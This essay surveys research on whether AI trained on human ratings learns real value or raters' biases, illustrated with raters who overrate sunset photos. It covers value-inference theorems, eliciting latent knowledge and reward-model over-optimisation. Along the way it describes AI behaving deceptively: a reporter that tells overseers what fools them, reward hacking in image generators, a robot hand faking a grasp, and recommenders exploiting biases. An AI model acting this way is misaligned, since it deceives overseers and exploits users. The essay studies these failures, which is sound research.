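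Of the differences between people and small models, Burns and colleagues worry most that large models learn from human text. A student has to work out a small language model's typical mistakes from its labels, because hardly anyone has written about them, whereas people have written an enormous amount about what they like. A pretrained model may therefore already know what most people would say about a picture, and this fits the ratings better than an idea of what is beautiful. Rating data would then resemble the test in which the question already included the supervisor's opinion. The researcher John Wentworth has argued that pretraining may capture human values, but even if it does, fine-tuning on ratings could bring out the model's knowledge of raters instead.

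Human text also contains many corrections of popular taste. Critics complain that the public overrates bright colours, and art historians record how the Impressionists went from ridicule to admiration. A model trained on this writing might correct ordinary raters' judgements towards those of the best critics in its training data. Experts' errors might be corrected in a similar way. Art professionals in the study by Prelec and colleagues undervalued expensive paintings, and a model trained on enough auction records might well correct this shared error, because the records contain the actual prices.

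It is less clear how a model could surpass the best critics. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining text probably contained the answers to many of their language tasks in some form, which may have made the students look better than they would on questions nobody had answered. To test whether the students could improve without such text, they had an old image classifier, AlexNet, label photographs for a model that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet was right 56.6 per cent of the time, the student 64.2 and the ceiling model 74.9, so the student closed about 42 per cent of the gap. The knowledge therefore does not have to come from text that already contains the answers. But photographs of dogs resemble one another regardless of people's opinions, whereas Rusnak's study of beautiful photographs could not separate beauty from people's choices about which pictures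 to take and share.

If pretraining has given the model the same weakness for bright colours as its raters, nothing in the process will correct it. Reinforcing the model's confidence, which worked so well on language tasks, could even do harm. Suppose a model has seen millions of glossy photographs and confidently prefers that look, while the raters rightly favour a rough woodcut. Reinforcement would then help the model overrule them. In chess, people would notice such an error because the model would start losing, but judgements of beauty have no equivalent test.

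Burns and colleagues suggest checking their results with children as the weak supervisors. Researchers could run a similar test for taste by fine-tuning a large model on beginners' ratings of paintings, then asking the same people to rate the paintings again after a year of study. The most useful evidence would come from paintings on which most of them changed their minds in the same direction. If the model's scores for those paintings were already closer to the later ratings, its knowledge from before the fine-tuning would have corrected an error that the beginners shared. If the model did better only on paintings where the first ratings were scattered, averaging those ratings might have worked as well.

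## Does the AI learn what is beautiful or what people call beautiful?

Suppose raters compare pairs of photographs and, for most pairs, pick the more beautiful one 80 per cent of the time. But they share a weakness for garish sunsets, which they pick over better photographs 80 per cent of the time. Training an AI on their choices could produce a *beauty model*, which scores pictures by how beautiful they are, or a *rater model*, which scores them by how likely these raters are to pick them.

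Nearly all the labels fit both models equally well, including the raters' random slips, which both models treat as noise. Only the sunset pairs distinguish the models, and they fit the rater model better. If one pair in a hundred includes a garish sunset, the rater model correctly predicts 80 per cent of the raters' choices and the beauty model 79.4 per cent. A developer who tests both on fresh choices by the same raters will therefore find the rater model slightly better, although only the beauty model could correct the raters.

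### A perfect model of people only imitates them

Christiano describes a general form of this problem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. Many researchers hope that an AI can infer what people want from what they say and do, and then pursue it more competently than those people can. Christiano makes the inference as easy as possible by imagining unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. For one of the photograph raters, the table would show which of any two pictures the rater would choose when fresh, when tired, or after three years at art school. Even with all this, Christiano thinks nobody knows how to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants.

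The usual way to improve a model is to make its predictions more accurate, but a model that predicts the rater perfectly will choose the garish sunset as often as the rater does. Christiano writes that perfect accuracy leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To do better than the rater, the AI also needs a model of the rater's mistakes, which determines which parts of the rater's behaviour it should discard.

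Goldberg's formulas and the low-temperature chess models relied on very simple models of this kind. The formulas treated any departure from a weighted sum as a mistake, and the chess models treated any uncommon move as one. Neither method would remove a consistent error, such as overrating sunsets.

Ordinary training can't supply a better model of human mistakes, because it rewards accurate prediction of the good and bad parts of a decision equally. Christiano doubts that writing such a model by hand would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. People are not rational agents with some noise added, and the most principled answer to what the human brain is optimising may be reproductive success, which isn't the answer anyone is looking for. He accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks such as driving, where it is fairly clear what people are trying to do.

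The table lists many different answers the rater would give if someone asked which of his choices were mistakes, depending on whom he had been talking to. He might disown the sunsets after an hour with an art teacher, but everything except the sunsets after an hour with a poster salesman. Choosing between these answers means deciding which conversation improved his judgement, and that again requires a view about what counts as a mistake.

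### What behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. (This is Stuart Armstrong, not the Armstrong who reviewed judgemental bootstrapping.) They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which gives a value to every action in every situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and all their biases. If the behaviour is π, then

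$$p(R) = \pi$$

The AI is given π in full and has to infer *R*. It can't do this without further assumptions, because every possible *R* is consistent with π. For any *R*, there is a planner that ignores *R* and produces π.

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they commonly prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both *p* and *R*. They show that, in any reasonable programming language, three absurd explanations are among the simplest available, since each takes little more to write down than the behaviour itself:

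- The person values nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what they do.
- The person is perfectly irrational and hates doing exactly what they do.

A sensible explanation is probably longer because it has to specify each bias in detail, although the argument for this is informal. For example, people change how much they will pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the person has the opposite preferences and acts against them.

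In the sunset example, suppose each picture has a number *q* for its composition, light and so on, and a number *c* for its saturation. A rater always picks the picture with the higher value of *q* + 0.5*c*. A sunset with *q* = 6 and *c* = 4 scores 8, and a misty harbour with *q* = 7 and *c* = 1 scores 7.5, so he picks the sunset. At least four explanations fit his choices.

| Explanation | What he values | How he chooses | Better picture by his values |
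|---|---|---|---|
| He likes strong colour | *q* + 0.5*c* | Picks what he values most | Sunset |
| Colour misleads him | *q* | Overestimates each picture by 0.5*c* | Harbour |
| He is perverse | −(*q* + 0.5*c*) | Picks what he values least | Harbour |
| He is indifferent | Nothing | Follows a habit | Neither |

All four explanations predict every choice he will ever make between two pictures. A million more ratings would measure the 0.5 more precisely, but would not show how much of it comes from his values and how much from his mistakes. The sunset is the better picture for him only if he truly values each point of saturation at more than a third of a point.

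Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is. To learn someone's values, an AI needs what they call normative assumptions, which are about what people value or how they make mistakes. No amount of observation can supply these assumptions. People must already share some of them, because they constantly judge one another irrational and often agree about it. But they don't share all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

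Almost everyone would accept the normative assumptions that people value something and don't reliably pick what they hate, and these rule out the last two rows of the table. Choosing between the first two rows is harder. Suppose the rater hangs both prints in his hall and after a month prefers the harbour. If long acquaintance reveals a person's values better than a first look does, as Hume thought, then his first choice was a mistake caused by colour. But he may have valued colour all along and grown tired of that sunset.

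So an AI may still be able to learn what people value, but the theorem shows that somebody has to supply an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest ones will be enough. A little outside information can settle a lot, as when Li and Cai used a limited number of correct labels to decide how far to trust each supervisor.

However, a wrong assumption about how people behave can badly mislead an AI. Steinhardt and Evans simulate an AI watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and puts it off until the last day. An AI that assumes she is rational apart from random noise becomes very confident by the sixth day that she doesn't care about the paper, while one that allows for procrastination never reaches that conclusion.

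Steinhardt and Evans also point out that a large mistake about someone's values may barely affect predictions. If a person does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth, a model in which they enjoy the task is right 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong could easily do worse. The beauty model scores 0.6 percentage points below the rater model for a similar reason. A correct model of someone's goals might make up for such losses by improving many small predictions. Steinhardt and Evans accept this, but note that language models that ignored grammar used to predict the next word better than models built on it.

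*AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (Armstrong, 2022) summarises a paper by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman on what a recommendation system might do with different kinds of knowledge. They conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values, since it can use the irrationalities to exploit people without giving them anything of value. For example, a program that knows colour misleads the rater could stop recommending pictures of sunsets to him, or it could exploit his mistake to sell him more of them.

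### Wentworth's case for optimism

Armstrong and Mindermann's AI starts with only behaviour and a preference for short programs. A pretrained model starts with much more, and Wentworth (2020) argues in *Alignment By Default* that this may include a concept of human values, in which case the labels need only identify it.

A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the information about its trees, but finding the trees in it would be hard. Yet when researchers look inside neural networks that have learned only to predict, they often find something as simple as a single neuron that responds to trees. Wentworth argues that this is because "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary of the information about one part of the world that is relevant to things far away. It leaves out the rest, such as the position of each cell. A network can't represent every cell, so it has to rely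 on such summaries, and networks of different designs tend to arrive at the same ones.

Wentworth thinks "human" is also a natural abstraction, and that humans have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He gives a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would develop a simple internal representation of human values.

Developers then train the model on data about what people want. The data are always a proxy for people's real values, and with enough good data the model would learn the proxy's faults as well. But if the data are so noisy that they are consistent with people's real values, the model can score well by using the concept of human values it already has as a stand-in for the proxy. It may then never learn that modelling the raters would work better.

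This works only if the labels are good enough to point to the right concept but too poor for the model to work out how people produced them. Wentworth says that there may be no labels that meet both conditions. He gives this route a 10 to 20 per cent chance of producing an AI that shares human values if the model has a simple concept of them. His overall estimate is about 10 per cent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

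A rough calculation shows how such a window could arise for the photographs. Measure the cost of specifying each hypothesis in bits, where every extra bit halves its initial probability. Suppose the pretrained model needs 10 bits to single out beauty from its other concepts, and 30 bits to describe these particular raters, with their weakness for sunsets. An ordinary label provides about a quarter of a bit of evidence for the beauty model over random guessing, so about 40 labels are enough to pay for the 10 bits. Each sunset pair provides on average

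$$0.8 \log_2\frac{0.8}{0.2} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.8} = 1.2 \text{ bits}$$

of evidence for the rater model over the beauty model. About 17 sunset pairs make up the 20-bit difference between them, and 17 sunset pairs come with about 1,700 labels. The beauty model is therefore the best explanation from about 40 labels to about 1,700. If the raters were noisier, so that both 80 per cent figures were 60, the window would run from about 350 labels to 17,000.

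Training a real network is messier than weighing hypotheses in this way, but leaving the window would look much like the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw in their student models. Commercial reward models are probably well outside the window. Ban and colleagues used one trained on about five million votes, which would include about 50,000 garish sunsets on the first set of figures.

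Wentworth also expects developers to try several kinds of training data and keep the models that seem to do what people want. This could help them find the window, but it could also select models that only look right to the developers, which he considers the most likely way for the plan to fail. For example, a developer who shares the raters' weakness for sunsets would find nothing wrong with the rater model.

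### The rival concept

The window depends heavily on the assumption that describing the raters takes 30 bits. But a language model has read so much of what people say about pictures that it very likely has a concept of what people on photography sites admire. If that concept takes 12 bits to describe instead of 30, two sunset pairs are enough to make it the better explanation, and the window ends at about 200 labels. If it takes no more bits than the concept of beauty, there is no window. There are also many such concepts, such as what tourists, critics or contest voters admire, which makes it more likely that one of them fits the labels better than beauty does.

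This seems to me the most serious difficulty for the optimistic case, since the labels are themselves things that people said.

 That would be less of a problem if popular opinion and beauty always agreed, but then the raters would need no correcting.

A reply posted under Wentworth's essay distinguishes two meanings of "human values". The first is what an ideal philosopher would endorse after long reflection. The writer of the reply could not recognise that concept from ten examples, and doubts that it is a natural abstraction. The second is whatever people mean when they use the phrase. Any model of human language will contain this concept, but it is full of contradictions, and an AI that pursued it might produce displays of virtue and do little to improve the world. The equivalent for pictures would be an AI that had learned which ones people call "stunning".

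Wentworth has since clarified that he is fairly confident only that the inputs to human values, the things people care about such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He is much less confident about the values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. For the rater, this would mean that a pretrained model has concepts of sunsets, saturation and composition, but not necessarily of how much each should count. Saturation is one of the simplest concepts the model has, so a bias towards it is easy to learn.

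Another objection, from a commenter discussing Wentworth's *The Plan 2025 Update*, is that concepts such as love and humour depend on the kind of mind that has them, and may not come naturally to an AI. Beauty could easily be another such concept. A model can still represent how people respond to pictures without responding that way itself, just as a deaf person can learn which chords sound tense. But the commenter is more worried about how people's values would develop as they learned and reflected. That development may depend on details of the human mind that no record of people's present responses contains.

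How much this distinction matters depends on what beauty is. If subjectivism is right, a model that predicts the raters' judgements is wrong about beauty only where the raters made slips. If Hume is right, beauty depends on what good critics would say, and the raters who supplied the labels are not those critics. The model could then end up using either the concept of raters' approval or that of good critics' approval, and it could well have learned the second from reading good critics.

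*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues that language models are already coming to do what people intend, and describes them as nice and somewhat naive. This behaviour is evidence that they have learned something close to human values. But an AI that had learned only what people approve of would also seem nice, because in ordinary cases people approve of the right things.

In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth proposes searching an AI's internal concepts for a good target instead of hoping that training finds it. Researchers would then have to recognise the right concept. If they tested candidate concepts of beauty on pictures that everyone agrees about, the concept of popular pictures would pass too.

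### Reporting and simulating

The same choice between concepts can arise over plain matters of fact. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera in the vault will show after any sequence of actions. People look at the forecasts and approve plans that appear to keep the diamond in place. But some plans would let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor must in some sense have information about the theft, since it correctly forecasts what the camera will show.

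The obvious solution is to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply answers for simple cases where they are sure what happened. Training might then produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* translates the predictor's internal information into human terms. For example, the predictor may keep track of what is at every point in space, and the translator would search those points for the diamond. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that answer.

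Both reporters answer every simple case correctly, so the training data doesn't favour either one. They disagree only when a plan would fool the people watching, and in those cases the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If people mislabelled even a few of the simple cases, training would favour the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes. The raters' mistakes about garish sunsets likewise lead training to favour the rater model.

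Christiano and colleagues test each proposed solution by looking for any plausible case in which it fails. If a human operator deliberately tampers with the camera in ways that would fool other people, and then labels the results truthfully, a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer will get some answers wrong. A reporter that simulates a very thorough viewer, who checks for every trick a human could devise, will get them right but will still miss tricks that rely on physics no human understands.

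Another proposal is to reward answers that are sensitive to the predictor's internal state, because a translator's answers should depend on that state, whereas a simulator needs only the video. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A simulator could use the internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the explanations a human would find plausible. Its answers would then vary with the state without reporting the information it contains.

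These counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it probably would. Christiano and colleagues look for worst cases because they want methods that keep working however capable AI becomes. A direct translator might be the easier thing to learn, especially if the predictor's concepts are close to human ones.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" restricts itself to simple questions with clear answers, such as where the diamond is, so it has a definite meaning to say that the predictor knows the answer. Beauty is harder, because a model can know that the harbour is more beautiful than the sunset only if there is such a fact and something in pretraining could have taught it. A direct translator could still help people judge pictures by telling them that someone had pasted in the sky or copied the composition from another photograph, and leave the verdict to them.

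Recent work gives mixed evidence on whether models' answers reflect what they have learned. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about an event from many of its responses, then asks the model for a single probability. In the best models, this answer provides over 90 per cent of the predictive power of the inferred belief. Weaker models' answers are much less predictive. Capable models' statements therefore fit the rest of their behaviour fairly well, but so would the statements of a model that simulated human opinion in everything it did.

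Other researchers try to read a model's internal activity by having a language model describe it. According to *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), on some tasks these descriptions contain only what the describing model could have worked out from the original text. Such a tool can look like a translator while acting as a simulator, drawing its own conclusions from evidence available to everyone.

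### Which concept do trained models adopt?

If pretrained models already have useful concepts, it should be possible to bring one out without any labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried this. Their program has a pretrained model label a set of examples and searches for the labels *D* with the highest score

$$U(D) = \alpha\,P(D) - I(D)$$

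Here *P*(*D*) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as preferring A to B and also B to A, and α sets their relative weight. The search starts with a few random labels, adds or changes one at a time, and usually keeps a change only if the score rises. Labels that all follow one concept the model understands are easy to predict from one another, so they score well.

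Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct ones on questions about mathematics and common misconceptions, and better than models trained on human labels at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies. In the test of helpfulness and harmlessness, the correct answer was the majority view of four people, while each human training label came from one person. We can't tell from this test whether the model found the concept of helpfulness or the concept of what most people would call helpful.

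Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make their method fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which the one that mentioned the sun always counted as better. The method did no better than chance, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem involves the sun.

They present this as a limitation, and it is one if the reader really does value poems about the sun. But if he has a weakness for them that he would rather not have, the method has ignored his mistake, which is what an AI meant to outperform his judgements should do. The experiment raises the sunset problem again, and whether its result is a failure or a success depends on which row of the table is true.

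A method that uses no labels also has no protection against finding the wrong concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks that contained a distracting feature alongside the intended one. In one task, the model had to pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem, and the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. In another, it had to classify political statements as true or false, and the statements also leaned left or right.

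Most of the methods found whichever feature was most prominent in the model, regardless of the prompt. They classified statements well by political leaning but poorly by truth. In comments from a news site, they likewise detected toxicity instead of other features. Neither training on easy questions with known answers nor combining several methods reliably fixed the problem.

These experiments used fairly small models, and larger ones may represent truth more prominently. But the results suggest that a model adopts the most prominent concept, which need not be the correct one. For photographs, that concept could well be popularity, which appears as a number beside millions of pictures on the web. Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with political value claims, hoping the methods would show low confidence about the value claims. None did so reliably, so a confident score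 for beauty would not be good evidence that the model had found a fact.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, point out that networks tend to learn simple patterns first, which helps them ignore scattered errors but not errors that follow a simple rule. "Agree with the user" and "prefer saturated colours" are both very simple rules, and if raters reward flattery, the first explains many of their labels.

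Harris and colleagues told a model, during training, what kind of evaluator had produced each reward. The model checked people's answers to one-digit additions. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 for accepting one, depending on how easily the imaginary evaluator could be flattered. After ordinary training, the model accepted 47.9 per cent of wrong answers. It accepted 21.6 per cent when each training example stated how easily the evaluator could be flattered and the final test described one who could not be flattered at all. The method worked well in six of nine runs and failed in the other three.

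They did something similar with political writing. They trained a model on articles labelled as strongly or moderately progressive or conservative, then asked it for unbiased ones. Its answers were even-handed 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent for a model trained on the same articles without labels. The original model was even-handed 82.0 per cent of the time before this training, so the labels offset only part of the harm caused by the biased articles.

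In both experiments, the model had seen only biased evaluators and still moved towards what an unbiased one would want. It could apparently represent the right answer separately from the rewarded answer once the prompts made that distinction useful. However, someone had to know what the bias was to describe it. To use the method on the photographs, a developer would have to tell the model that these raters overrate saturated colour, but the raters might say they simply like it.

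## What happens when the learned standard is used to choose or create?

If a reward model overrates garish sunsets, its accuracy barely drops as long as such sunsets are rare. The error matters much more when a developer uses the model to find the best picture in a million, or trains an image generator to make pictures the model scores highly. Pictures reach the top of the list partly because they are good and partly because the model overrates them, and a longer search is more likely to find the pictures it overrates most.

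### Why the highest score misleads

Suppose a picture's score is its true value plus an error. Both are standard normal, meaning that they follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are independent of each other. About one picture in 430 scores 4 or more. A picture that scores exactly 4 could be superb with no error, or mediocre with an enormous error, but a good picture with a fairly large error is more likely than either. Its expected value is 2. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which for normal variables with an average of zero is

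$$E[\text{value} \mid \text{score}] = \text{score} \times \frac{\text{Var(value)}}{\text{Var(value)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

If the error had only a third of the variance of the value, a score of 4 would mean an expected value of 3.

The score overstates the value of the top-scoring picture here, but a longer search still finds better pictures. The best-scoring of 100 pictures has an expected value of 1.8, compared with 3.1 for the best-scoring of 100,000.

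Now suppose the scoring has a flaw. One picture in 10,000 happens to contain a texture that adds 10 points to its score but nothing to its value.

| Pictures searched | Winner's expected value without the flaw | Winner's expected value with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

With the flaw, a developer would do better picking from 100 pictures than from 100,000. A test on ordinary pictures would hardly reveal the problem, because the flaw lowers the correlation between score and value only from .707 to .705.

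A much larger search would improve the result again, because it would find many pictures with the texture and could pick a good one. This works only because the texture always adds the same 10 points. If some errors are far larger than others, a longer search keeps finding bigger ones. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of high-scoring items falls back to the average as the score rises. A picture with an extremely high score is then no better, on average, than one picked at random. If the error is independent and light-tailed, like the bell curve, value keeps rising with the score.

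Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores that two open text reward models gave to thousands of samples. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and a deliberate search for high-scoring strings found only modest scores, so heavy tails are probably not the main problem with reward models of this kind. But the reassuring half of the theorem also requires errors to be independent of value, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice.

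### Measuring over-optimisation

Goodhart's law is the adage that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A developer can't use it to work out how far they can safely pursue a measure. To find that out, a researcher needs to know the true value of a great many outputs, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive.

Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by using a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as correct by definition. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers to written requests. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of those comparisons to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score and checked how the gold model scored them.

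They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In *reinforcement learning*, training changes the language model itself so that it tends to write answers that score well. To compare amounts of optimisation, the researchers used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 5.9. If *d* is the square root of the KL, the improvement in the gold score follows these curves closely:

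$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets how quickly optimisation helps at first, β sets how quickly the benefit wears off, and each method has its own values of both. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The second falls more gently and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

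If, for example, α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks when the proxy picks from about 1,400 answers, with a gain of 1.25 standard deviations. With 60,000 answers, the gain falls to 1.16, even though the proxy's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, for example, a proxy may learn that longer is better without limit. This rule works until answers are longer than any in the data, when the score keeps rising but quality falls. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Independent bell-curve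 errors can't explain the decline, because with such errors value always rises with the score.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times brought no improvement, while using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL.

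*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve also fit these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Another common precaution is to penalise the language model for moving far from its original behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this worked no better than stopping the training early. Kwa and colleagues show that it can fail completely when the errors in the learned score are heavy-tailed. A model can behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally produce an output with an enormous score. This gives it a high average score and a tiny KL divergence from the original model, but its outputs are no better than before.

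The gold model let Gao and colleagues measure the gap between a proxy and the judge whose labels it learned from. They point out a second gap, which these measurements leave out, between what a judge's labels reward and what the judge wants. In an earlier experiment, a simulated robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. A perfect proxy for those people's verdicts would also have rewarded the trick. Any error that human judges share belongs to this second gap, so the curves probably understate how soon optimisation goes wrong when people supply the labels.

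### Over-optimised pictures

Over-optimisation is often easy to see in images. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to score highly on HPS, a reward model of human preferences. Its HPS score and a separate aesthetic score both rose, but the colours became unnaturally strong and the pictures matched their descriptions less well. Generators trained on HPS or other rewards also drew warped tennis rackets, people with duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

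The rewards were largely insensitive to such faults. In a test on 202 pairs of images, one distorted and one not, HPS scored the undistorted image higher only 53 per cent of the time, and the aesthetic score did worse than chance. Adding a second reward, for containing the right objects, helped only partly. Hong and colleagues then used about 200 examples to build a further reward that penalised distortion, which made the results more realistic. When they combined it with HPS, the realism rating on a benchmark rose from .45 to .58, while the aesthetic rating fell from .61 to .55. Whether the pictures improved overall depends on how much weight each quality gets, and the benchmark gives realism twice as much.

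The same thing can happen to a single picture. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes a program that repeatedly adjusts the random numbers a generator turns into an image, in order to raise the image's aesthetic score. Without restraint, the score rose while two other measures of quality, which the program was not optimising, steadily fell. All three measures are proxies, but a picture that improves by one and gets worse by the others probably hasn't become more beautiful.

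### How much optimisation can the data support?

More comparisons make a proxy safer to optimise, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the gain in true value for a simplified case:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

*M* is the number of comparisons, *K* is the KL that the developer allows, σ is the standard deviation of the true values, and *p* is the fraction of all possible outputs that suit a given request. The limit exists because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* outputs and, in the simplified case, give no information about any others. The most a developer can do is pick the best suitable output among those 2*M*, and the best of *N* draws from a bell curve is only about σ√(2 log *N*) above the average. *K* limits the search similarly, because a KL of *K* allows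 roughly as much selection as picking the best of *e*<sup>*K*</sup> outputs.

By this formula, doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, so a developer with a thousand comparisons would need a trillion. The formula unrealistically assumes that one comparison reveals nothing about other outputs, when what a reward model learns about one sunset partly applies to the next. But in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain did grow in line with √(log *M*), far more slowly than *M* or √*M*. For the smallest proxies, log *M* fitted about as well. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula on human preferences.

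This makes it less reassuring that commercial reward models learn from millions of votes. Increasing the number of comparisons from one million to five million raises √(log *M*) by only about 6 per cent.

### When a proxy teaches better than the truth

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a more accurate reward model is often not better to train on, because reinforcement learning depends on the differences between the scores of outputs that the model being trained currently produces. If those scores are nearly equal, the model learns slowly, even if the scores rank every output correctly. In the same way, an art teacher might mark all of a beginner's sketches between 2.0 and 2.1 and save the rest of the scale for paintings the beginner can't yet make. Even if the marks are perfectly fair, the beginner will learn faster from a less discerning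 teacher who gives some sketches a 2 and others a 6.

Razin and colleagues call the spread of these scores *reward variance*. They prove that as this variance shrinks, the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least in inverse proportion to the variance's cube root, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer.

In their main experiment, a large reward model again supplied the true rewards. The variance of its scores on the language model's initial outputs was .26, while the proxies' ranged from .31 to .63. The proxies ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of pairs of those outputs correctly, but during the first couple of passes through the training data, training on a proxy could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward. A version of the true reward that kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together, with a variance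 of .11, did worse than less accurate models. With longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

So for a while, an inaccurate standard can be the better one to learn from. The proxy still isn't the better judge, since it got more than a third of the pairs wrong. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always best for choosing between finished outputs, so the proxy loses its advantage there. The variance also depends on what the learner currently produces, so the best reward model for one learner may be a poor one for another.

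### Going back to the judge

One remedy for a proxy that fails on outputs unlike those it learned from is to ask the judge about the new outputs and retrain the proxy. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, with a new proxy for each, should raise the final gold score by β*d* log *k*, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round. The extra rounds reduce the part of the problem that β measures, but noise still exaggerates high scores.

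Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a reward model as the judge. Over-optimisation became less severe with each round, but most of the improvement had come by the third, and a little remained after the fourth with every method they tried. Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest. Restarting from the original language model each round was also safer, because a model that had already over-optimised often failed to recover.

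Ratings give a model little information about what is wrong with a short story. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026), the judge explains its verdicts in words. In the basic procedure, the researchers train a model on a proxy's score until the judge's score starts to fall. They then pause training, collect new written feedback from the judge, use it to update the proxy, and resume training.

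The test used Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, to write stories of about 1,000 words. The expert judge was a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, which discussed each story's merits and gave it a mark out of 100. Training Qwen directly on the expert's marks improved its stories by 39 points, which was treated as the upper limit, but this took on the order of 100,000 of the expert's evaluations. When Qwen trained on marks from a copy of itself that used the same grading instructions, it gained only 8 per cent as much before over-optimising.

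Turning the expert's feedback into a marking guide for the weak grader raised this to 35 per cent, with about a fiftieth of the expert evaluations. Fine-tuning the grader to reproduce the expert's written assessments worked better, reaching about 80 per cent of the ceiling with up to a twentieth of the evaluations and the full ceiling with a third. In these runs the researchers updated the grader at fixed intervals instead of waiting for over-optimisation, because updating on a fixed schedule held up better.

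A grader that learned only from the expert's numerical marks over-optimised within 200 steps of every update, but one that learned only from the written comments did as well as one that learned from both. This is probably because a mark of 62 could reflect a dull ending or clumsy dialogue, and a grader that misidentifies the fault will reward the wrong changes.

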